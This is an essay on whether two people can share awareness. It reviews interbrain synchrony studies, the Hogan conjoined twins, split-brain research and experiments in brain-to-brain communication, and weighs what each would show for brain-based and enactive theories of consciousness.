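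For each person, the team measured how much the EEG pattern differed between every two of the 16 shapes, 120 pairs in all. They then checked whether shapes that produced similar patterns in one partner's brain also did so in the other's. From 45 to 180 milliseconds after a shape appeared, partners matched no better than shuffled pairs who had seen the same shapes in the same order. After that, real partners matched better during several periods up to 425 milliseconds, and the late match lasted longer in the second half of the experiment.

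Shared rules only partly explained why partners' brain activity matched. Among the 16 pairs for whom the comparison was possible, real partners still matched better than people who had independently chosen the same rules. Moerel and colleagues suggest that partners refined their strategies together, since they got joint feedback and could talk during the 19 breaks. The extra match disappeared when partners looked at the same shapes in a task that didn't involve the rules.

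This is good evidence that working with someone can change how a person's brain processes what they see, but weak evidence that the two people share an experience. The method compares each person's responses over the whole experiment, so two people who had learned to sort the shapes in the same way would match even if researchers had recorded them a week apart.

### Knowing that someone else is looking

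Many experiments compare people doing something together with people doing it alone. But people who are together also know they are together, and this knowledge can change brain activity without any interaction. In *Covert neural and autonomic signatures of shared perception*, 33 people each judged 640 times which way a cloud of dots was moving. An assistant to the researchers sat nearby, and a divider determined whether the assistant could see the dots too. The assistant didn't interact with the participants, who got no feedback.

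Participants judged the dots equally well whether or not the assistant could see them. But when the assistant could, participants' pupils were larger, and their EEG differed even before the dots appeared. The researchers interpret this as a kind of social alertness. If two people in an experiment were both alert in this way, their brain activity might look more alike simply because each knew about the other.

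Valencia and Froese describe a study in which pairs played a cooperation game. Players always faced the same human partner, but the researchers sometimes told them it was a computer. Their brains synchronised more when they believed the partner was human. Valencia and Froese think this may reflect how engaged the players were. The result also suggests that players' beliefs about their partner affected synchrony, even when those beliefs were false.

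### Can fast rhythms cross between people?

Valencia and Froese also use synchrony to answer Clark's argument that the body is too slow to be part of the machinery of experience. They point out that hyperscanning studies have found synchrony even in the fast gamma range. One of these studies, *Brain-to-Brain Synchrony during Naturalistic Social Interactions* (Kinreich, Djalovski and colleagues, 2017), recorded 104 adults in conversation and found gamma synchrony between romantic partners but not between strangers.

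This does not show that fast signals pass between people. A shared laugh is slow, but if it sets off a burst of gamma in both brains, the bursts will overlap. There may also be less gamma synchrony than the recordings suggest. In *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony*, Cassioli, Bellaert and colleagues (2025) think researchers are unlikely to be able to detect gamma synchrony, because behaviour changes too slowly and muscles produce electrical signals in the same range. The couples' synchrony was concentrated in moments of eye contact and positive feeling, when people are likely to be smiling.

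Valencia and Froese's second reply is that fast rhythms within a brain are often nested in slower ones, so a slow interaction could organise fast activity in two brains. That is plausible, but one signal can also organise two separate systems, as when orchestras in different cities follow the same broadcast of a conductor. Recordings from bats fit the idea that only the slow part is shared. Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022), in *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, found that activity common to two interacting bats changed slowly, while the differences between their brains changed fast.

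Froese, Loh and Putri (2024) later predicted, in *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, that the more personally involved someone is in an interaction, the less orderly their brain activity becomes and the lower the synchrony is on average. In their computer model of two simple brains, widening the range of rhythms in each one cut the correlation between them from 0.32 to 0.045. The model assumes, but does not test, that involvement makes rhythms more varied. If synchrony reflects integration between people but involvement reduces it, neither high nor low synchrony is a clear sign of a shared experience.

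### Do the findings replicate?

Reviews find many positive results but little agreement on methods. Cassioli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 near-infrared studies in which cooperating pairs synchronised more than other pairs by 1.98 standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. A meta-analysis of 22 EEG studies found that people's situation had a smaller effect, 0.66. Cassioli and colleagues suspect that both figures are overestimates, because many of the studies did not control well for other sources of synchrony.

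*Non-verbal joint action in healthy adults* (De Fano, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 EEG studies of people acting together. It found no consensus on how to analyse the data, and results differed in frequency range and brain area. A 2026 study of 42 couples (*Positive interactions and active mentalizing facilitate inter-brain synchronization in couples*) found more synchrony during positive than negative interactions, but in the beta range, whereas the 2017 study found it in the gamma range.

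Valencia and Froese had noticed this variety and took it as a sign that interaction matters in general. It could also arise because researchers test so many possible links. With 32 electrodes on each head, there are 1,024 possible links between two brains, and testing each in five frequency ranges makes 5,120 tests. Without correction for the number of tests, about 256 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

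*Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data* repeats a warning that the field is heading for a replication crisis, but reports a successful replication. Mothers and their four- to six-year-old children synchronised more when they solved a problem together than when they worked separately. The difference remained after correcting for blood flow in the scalp, which had inflated the estimates.

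### What synchrony would have to explain

Even if future studies remove all these doubts and show that two people's brains synchronise because each affects the other, synchrony would still be a relation between two brains, and each brain could have its own experience. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* points out that two people can align neurally while their emotions diverge. In an argument, for instance, both may follow every word while one is furious and the other amused.

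Valencia and Froese propose passing weak alternating currents through two people's heads to raise or lower the synchrony between their brains, and asking how connected they feel. In 2017, Giacomo Novembre and colleagues found that pairs tapped their fingers in time more accurately after stimulation at 20 cycles a second if the two currents had risen and fallen together. Another study that year found no such benefit. Stimulation is a better test than recording alone, because each brain can receive the same current while only the timing between them changes. But if the timing helped people coordinate their movements, they might feel closer because the task was going well.

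The enactive view needs a stronger result, in which the interaction explains an experience that neither brain's activity explains. Researchers could use a player's brain activity to predict how clearly she felt her partner's presence in a perceptual crossing experiment, then test whether adding her partner's brain activity and the synchrony between them improves the prediction. If the brain-based view is right, these additions would not improve a prediction based on a complete record of her own brain activity.

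No recording captures everything a brain does, and scalp electrodes miss most of it. When two players respond to each other, each player's brain signals carry information about what the other's electrodes missed. Adding a partner's signals could therefore improve predictions of a player's experience even if that experience depended on her brain alone. To be convincing evidence that it depends on more than her own brain, the improvement would have to persist as recordings of her brain got better.

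## What would a joint awareness between two connected brains show?

In hyperscanning experiments, one person's brain can affect the other's only through muscles and senses. Some researchers hope to connect brains directly, so that signals pass between two people as they pass between the two halves of one brain. The two people might then have joint awareness in its strongest sense, a single experience that belongs to both of them.

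Suppose engineers connect Anna's brain to Ben's, and Anna reports that she can see what Ben is looking at. Three different things might have happened:

- Transmission: signals from Ben's brain give Anna an experience of her own, which may be nothing like his.
- Matching: Anna and Ben have similar experiences, one each, like two people looking at the same poster.
- Sharing: there is one experience, and both of them have it.

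Nobody has connected two adults' brains in this way. The closest cases are a pair of twins whose brains grew together and patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two hemispheres of the brain.

### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are joined at the head. A band of tissue between their brains seems to link one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays signals from every sense except smell, so their doctors thought that what one girl sensed might reach the other.

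*Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes the most direct test, done on the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana. When they were two, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes recorded a strong response over the visual area at the back of Krista's brain, and the test also worked with the roles reversed. The neurosurgeon did not publish the results. Scalp electrodes are imprecise, and because the twins' skulls are joined, some of the activity may have spread from Tatiana's brain.

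At a check-up when the girls were four, their neurologist held a red crayon in front of Tatiana and a purple one in front of Krista and asked each to name the colour. Tatiana answered "blue" and Krista answered "red", as if each had seen the other's crayon. The neurologist then gave Tatiana a toy turkey where Krista couldn't see it and asked Krista what it was, and Krista answered, "Robin?"

Dominus spent five days with the family and saw each girl name toys that only her sister could see and point to where someone was touching her sister's body, though at other times they failed. The neuroscientist David Carmel suggested that one girl might be guessing from tiny movements her sister made. Nobody had run a controlled study that would rule this out.

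Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. For *A case of shared consciousness*, a philosophical study of the twins, Tom Cochrane (2020) found no thorough first-hand scientific report and relied largely on television documentaries and newspapers. In one documentary, both girls howled at the same moment during a headache, and Tatiana said they both had it. After Tatiana hurt herself in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but it hadn't hurt. The family says the girls talk to each other silently. *God made it so they would never have to be alone*, in Maclean's, reports that their mother thought this ability became less reliable after Tatiana had a seizure in 2015, though they could still see through each other's eyes.

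The sources sometimes disagree. Dominus and Maclean's report that Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana can't stand it, but Cochrane reports the reverse. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has said that the girls fall asleep together, while Cochrane cites a documentary in which one can sleep while the other is awake.

The twins' shared moods may not depend on the bridge. In Vancouver Magazine's *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?* (2011), their neurosurgeon said that the girls also exchange chemical messengers through their blood, so a stress hormone released in one body could affect both.

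Some of these claims would be easy to check. Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. A better test would be for a researcher to choose the number and tell only one twin through an earphone, since two sisters may have the same favourite numbers. But their neurosurgeon did not want to make them medical curiosities, and in 2025 Koch said their parents kept scientists away.

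### One headache or two?

If the family's reports are accurate, the twins are at least an example of transmission. Cochrane argues that some of their experiences are probably shared. He doesn't think the girls have one mind, because they quarrel, like different things, and can each move limbs that the other cannot. On his view, they could both have the same sensation of a stroke on Krista's cheek while each also has feelings that the other lacks. He compares this to two people who share the experience of the note D, which one hears with F sharp in a major chord and the other with F natural in a minor chord.

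Cochrane accepts that no report from the girls could establish that they share an experience. If both describe a pain in the same words, they might be sharing one pain or having two very similar ones. Brain scans would help only a little. Activity clearly out of step between the two brains would suggest separate experiences, but activity in step would fit either view. The case for sharing would be stronger if both girls reported seeing motion while only one brain's motion area was active. Even then, each girl would need some activity in her own brain to make the report, and that activity might complete a separate experience.

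Cochrane describes a test that would work in principle. Researchers could try to change how a sensation feels to one twin without changing how it feels to the other. If they succeeded, there would be two experiences. Cochrane thinks that if it were impossible, there would be one. But failing to do it wouldn't show that it is impossible. An engineer who can reach only the aerial shared by two televisions can't change one picture without changing the other, yet there are still two pictures. Before concluding that the twins share one experience, researchers would have to know that they had tried everything beyond the point where the signals divide.

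Since tests can't settle the question, Cochrane relies on an argument about where in the brain experiences occur. Neuroscientists have found no single place where the brain assembles everything a person is conscious of. He infers that each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes it and isn't copied elsewhere. Signals from Krista's injured arm go through her thalamus before they reach Tatiana. If some of the pain's felt quality arises in Krista's thalamus, and both girls are conscious of it, they are conscious of the same thing.

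This argument depends on the claim that activity in the thalamus is part of how a pain feels. Damaging a site can remove an aspect of experience, and stimulating it can produce one, but both would also be true if the site only relayed signals. Global workspace theorists would add that processing in the thalamus becomes conscious only through wider activity, which takes place separately in each twin's brain. Cochrane replies that such activity might make the pain conscious without containing its felt quality, but this is the point in dispute. For vision, the girls' neurosurgeon proposes something closer to matching. He thinks the signal divides at the thalamus and each girl's own visual cortex processes it, one slightly later than the other.

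People usually know their own experiences in a way that nobody else can. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* (2022) uses the case of two connected brains to ask whether this would still be true if a mental state could have more than one subject.

### Dividing one brain

Split-brain patients are the reverse case, because surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. When researchers flash "hot" to the left of where a patient is looking and "dog" to the right, only the right hemisphere receives "hot" and only the left receives "dog". The patient, whose left hemisphere controls speech, says "dog". When asked to use the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to draw what they saw, the patient draws a fire, and neither hemisphere combines the words into "hot dog".

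Such patients feel unchanged after the operation, and people who know them notice little difference, though many textbooks conclude that they have two minds. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by twelve researchers, some of whom had publicly disagreed, notes that patients can also report a flash of light anywhere in view, by speaking or with either hand. The hemispheres may exchange information through deeper connections that the surgeons leave intact. They may also cue each other through small movements of the eyes or face, similar to Carmel's explanation of the twins. The review concludes that the evidence cannot show whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two, and allows that the answer may be something in between.

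More recent work has not settled the matter. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study, found that a patient no longer combined the two halves of a scene automatically but could still do so deliberately. It concluded that the conscious mind stays unified, but two minds that had learned to cooperate might also be able to combine the halves deliberately.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a brain whose halves exchange little information contains one subject or two. Integrated information theory predicts two, and global workspace theory seems to imply the same. According to recurrent processing theory, a person may have experiences without being able to combine or report them, so the brain could still contain one. The same disagreement would arise over two people whose brains engineers had joined.

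One recent case suggests that the brain's hemispheres may need only a small connection to share information. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four patients. Three had lost the whole corpus callosum and showed the usual failures to combine information. The fourth still had about a centimetre at the back, which researchers usually associate with vision, so the team expected him to fail the tests of touch and language. He passed every test, including naming objects he held in his left hand without seeing them. However, his hemispheres had been fully connected for 22 years before the surgery, and he took the tests about six years after it, so two adult brains might not do nearly as well with a link of that size. His results also show only that information passed freely between his hemispheres, which could also happen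 between two separate subjects.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test that could also be used on connected people. Researchers would ask each hemisphere to secretly choose one of four options and signal its choice by imagining something, then decode the two choices separately. If the hemispheres chose independently, they would agree about a quarter of the time, and repeated disagreement would be strong evidence of two agents. Agreement would be much weaker evidence of a single agent, because two connected agents could coordinate. Two agents might also share a pain, so the test could indicate how many agents there are but not how many experiences.

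### Two bits a minute

Existing brain-to-brain interfaces record activity in one brain and use it to stimulate another. In 2013, Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory used implanted electrodes to send signals from one rat's motor cortex to another's. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes how the signals helped the second rat choose between two tasks. That same year, Rajesh Rao and colleagues connected two people. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) explains that when one person imagined moving a hand to play a computer game, a magnetic pulse to the other person's motor cortex made that person's hand move.

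The clearest figures on how much information a link between two brains can carry come from *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014). A man in India sent the words "hola" and "ciao" in binary to two people in France, one word to each. He imagined moving his hands for a 1 and his feet for a 0, and electrodes on his scalp picked up the difference. In France, a robot held a magnetic coil against the receiver's head. A pulse at one angle made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant 1, and a pulse at another angle produced no flash, which meant 0. The receivers wore earplugs and eye masks so that they couldn't tell the angle in any other way.

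Each word was 20 bits long, and the team sent it seven times to correct for errors. In the two transmissions, 11% and 4% of the bits arrived wrong, but both words were received correctly. The link carried 2 bits a minute, so each word took about 70 minutes. A human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits in one second, which would take nine and a half years over this link.

Later human links have mostly varied the task without sending much more information. *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (2015) used flashes to let two people play a guessing game. *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used focused ultrasound to stimulate the part of the receiver's brain that handles touch in the left or right hand. In *BrainNet* (2019), two people who could see a game like Tetris told a third, who couldn't, whether to rotate a block,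 and the groups got it right about 81% of the time.

All of these experiments transmit information between brains. Grau's sender imagined moving his hands, while the receiver saw a flash and decoded it as a 1. Their experiences were dissimilar and connected only by an agreed code. Grau and colleagues describe the result as communication between minds, which is fair in the sense that one conscious person sent a message and another received it, as happens with a telegram.

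Reading from brains has improved faster than writing to them. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, mention two systems that turn brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute. But the output is text, which another person still has to read or hear.

### Plans for a larger link

The idea of a much larger connection is over forty years old. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested implanting a device that would turn neural activity into microwaves and back, so that two people could understand each other as the two hemispheres of a brain do. The philosopher William Hirstein has argued that two people with connected brains could share a single conscious state, which he calls "mindmelding".

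Koch described the best-known version in a 2025 debate (Mind Matters, *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*). He imagined adding 200 million fibres between his brain and his opponent's, about as many as the corpus callosum contains. At first he would see through the other man's eyes, as if wearing a headset. Past some threshold, one new mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would abruptly replace both of theirs.

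This prediction comes from integrated information theory, which holds that there are two subjects as long as each brain is much better integrated than the pair. Once the pair has the highest phi, it becomes the only subject. The theory doesn't allow two subjects to overlap, so it rules out Cochrane's shared headache. If Koch is right, Anna and Ben would go from having separate experiences to no longer existing as separate people, without sharing any experience. When his opponent pointed out that the Hogan twins are still two people, Koch replied that their bridge joins their thalami but each twin still has her own hemispheres.

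Koch says that the experiment will happen, but the technology is a long way off. Neuralink's first human implants had 1,024 electrodes, and the connection he has in mind has roughly 200,000 times as many fibres. Koch and Hartmut Neven of Google have also proposed expanding a person's consciousness by linking the brain to a quantum computer. In their Scientific American article, *Experiments Prepare to Test Whether Consciousness Arises from Quantum Weirdness*, they wrote that this stage was still purely conceptual.

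The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe wants to test whether a machine can be conscious by connecting it directly to a person's brain. On its web page, his laboratory at the University of Tokyo proposes replacing one of the person's hemispheres with an artificial one. Surgeons would cut the three bundles that join the hemispheres and insert a thin sheet of electrodes, coated with living tissue so that the cut fibres would grow onto it. If the person then experienced the half of the visual field that the machine handled, Watanabe thinks we would have to conclude that the machine was conscious.

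That conclusion doesn't follow, because the machine might only transmit signals about the left side of the scene, while the person's remaining hemisphere produces the whole experience. Tatiana may similarly use her own visual cortex to see what Krista's eyes take in. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes a similar problem. If a chip replaced part of someone's brain and processed information in the same way, the person would give the same reports whether or not the chip contributed any experience. Watanabe could reply that the fibres between normal hemispheres coordinate two visual fields and don't copy one into the other. Researchers could test whether the machine's own processing is needed by disconnecting the machine and feeding the person a recording of its signals. If the person still saw the left side of the scene, it would not be needed.

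Karim Jerbi and Jordan O'Byrne of the University of Montreal have planned a much less invasive experiment, which they describe in an interview with Chipkin (2022), *Expanding the Mind (Literally)*. They would connect a person's brain to a computer in a closed loop. A scanner would record brain activity while the person looked at an ambiguous pattern, and a program would work out what the person was starting to see, such as a face, and change the pattern to match. Jerbi and O'Byrne expect integrated information theory to imply that, if the exchange were fast and rich enough, the computer would become part of the physical basis of the person's consciousness. Participants would describe the experience, complete a questionnaire from research on psychedelic drugs, and later compare the experience with a replay of the same video.

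Jerbi admits that a negative result might mean only that the set-up was too limited. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because a picture that responds to one's thoughts would be odd to see on any theory. The signals would return through the participant's eyes, so this is a feedback loop through perception and not a direct link. Tononi and Koch, the leading supporters of integrated information theory, have also argued that conventional digital computers integrate almost no information, whatever program they run, so they might not expect the computer to become part of a joint awareness.

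### What each view would predict

The table shows what the main views seem to imply about Anna and Ben. Supporters of these views might well state some of these predictions differently.

| View | What Anna needs in order to see what Ben sees | What one experience belonging to both would need | A result that would be hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | The right activity in her brain | Neural activity that serves both of them at once, which some theories rule out | Her experience changes while activity in her brain stays exactly the same |
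| Sensorimotor | Signals that change in regular ways with movements she makes or controls | Joint control of how they explore the scene | She sees clearly through Ben's eyes at once, without practice or any control over them |
| Living-body | The right brain activity in a living body | Two bodies that regulate themselves as one | One mind arises in two people whose bodies remain entirely separate |
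| Social | Much the same as on the brain-based view, but to be aware of Ben himself she needs him to respond to her | An exchange through the link in which each responds to the other | A recording of Ben's signals gives her a lasting, clear sense that he is there |

The Hogan twins don't help us choose between these views. Because their heads are joined, when one girl turns her head, what both girls see changes, so a sensorimotor theorist can say that each has learned how her sister's view changes with movement. They also share blood vessels, which makes their case easier to explain for someone who thinks one experience needs one living body.

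The sensorimotor theory makes the most testable of these predictions. Engineers could send signals from Ben's visual cortex to the part of Anna's brain that handles touch. Hurley and Noë's account implies that she would feel the signals as touch at first, and that they would start to seem like sight once she could control where Ben looked. If control made no difference, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If control did change her experience, defenders of the brain-based view could again attribute the change to training.

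### Beyond the skull

Chalmers explains why opponents of extended minds are untroubled by cases like a successful link between two brains, even though such a link would seem to refute the view that consciousness is in the head. He discusses Clark's example of Diva, who can no longer do division after a minor brain injury. Engineers give her an external silicon circuit that does the lost step and exchanges signals directly with the rest of her brain. This is an extended circuit, meaning hardware outside the head that connects to the brain without passing through the senses or muscles.

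Clark thought that anyone who accepted Diva's circuit as part of her thinking had accepted the main principle of his book. The philosopher Katalin Farkas objected that this made the principle too easy to accept, since even its strongest critics agree that such a circuit could be part of someone's mind. Chalmers came to agree, and now reserves the term "extended mind" for cases in which a person interacts with outside things through perception and action, as Otto does with his notebook. He grants that consciousness could extend as Diva's arithmetic does, if engineers moved some of its neural basis into a circuit outside the skull.

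Ben's brain could be an extended circuit for Anna in the same way. If they shared an experience, its physical basis would span both their heads, so the skull would not be the boundary of consciousness. But that basis would still consist of neural activity and the wires that connect it, as the brain-based view requires. The link bypasses the eyes and hands that are central to the sensorimotor theory. Anna and Ben would each keep a living body, a lifetime of acting in the world and a social life, so the experiment would not test whether consciousness needs any of those.

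It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a full merger had succeeded. Zohny and Savulescu point out that two people might seem to have become one mind because they spoke with one voice, while a second stream of consciousness continued that could not be reported. Researchers still have this worry about split-brain patients, even though they have been able to question them since the 1960s.

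A failure would be even less informative. If Anna and Ben remained two people after engineers connected 200 million fibres, Koch's prediction would be in doubt, but he could say the fibres joined the wrong areas or carried the wrong signals. The twins' brains have adapted to their bridge since before birth, and Cochrane thinks unrelated adults would need a long time to adjust. Defenders of the brain-based view could accept the failure, because they claim that one brain is enough for experience, not that two brains can combine. Enactive theorists might point out that the two bodies were still separate, but the failure would not show that this was why.

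### Changing the company and keeping the brain the same

A more informative experiment would vary the interaction and keep Anna's brain activity the same. For example, Anna could play the perceptual crossing game with Ben and report a clear sense that he was there. Researchers would then reproduce that activity in her brain while Ben was out of the building. If the brain-based view is right, she would feel his presence just as clearly.

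Replaying Ben's movements isn't enough, because a recording would not respond to Anna and her brain activity would soon differ from that in the first game. The researchers would have to record her original brain activity in detail, then impose it on a brain that is producing activity of its own and remembers the first game. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no method can follow more than a tiny fraction of them at once. The researchers would also have to decide how exact the match must be, and whether it should include slow chemical signals as well as the firing of neurons. If Anna's experience differed, a defender of the brain-based view could always attribute the difference to whatever the researchers had failed to match.

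Even with perfect technology, Anna's report could not refute the brain-based view, because her brain controls what she says. If her brain activity matched until she had finished answering, she would give the same answer whether or not her experience had been the same. If the match ended earlier, her answer could differ, but the cause might be something that happened to her brain or body after the experience was over.

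An imperfect version could still be useful. Researchers could record players' brains through hundreds of live and replayed rounds, pair live rounds with replayed ones in which a player's brain activity was similar, and compare how clearly the player felt the partner's presence. If the difference between live and replayed partners disappeared in these pairs, that would suggest that the interaction affects the experience through the matched activity. Any remaining difference would be harder to interpret, since it might come from activity the researchers had missed. The experiment would therefore be better at supporting the brain-based view than at refuting it, and an enactive theorist could fairly object to that.

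### How anyone would know

The enactive theorist could also point out that all these experiments depend on reports and behaviour. Researchers would have to ask Anna and Ben what they were experiencing, watch how they treated each other and judge whether their answers fitted together. Even a brain signal counts as a sign of consciousness only because it goes with what people say and do. It would follow that people establish joint awareness together, as whole persons who understand one another's questions, and that nobody could discover it by examining neurons alone.

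This describes the research fairly and gives good reason to distrust any claim of joint awareness based only on brain recordings. But Searle's reply to Bennett and Hacker applies here too, because how people find out about an experience is not what the experience consists of.

The enactive argument is stronger for mutual awareness than for a single experience with two subjects. When two friends watch a firework together, their readiness to respond to each other may be part of what makes their awareness mutual. But a single experience could have two subjects without either noticing that the other has it. For example, if Krista and Tatiana shared one headache, they were already sharing it before the interviewer asked whose it was.
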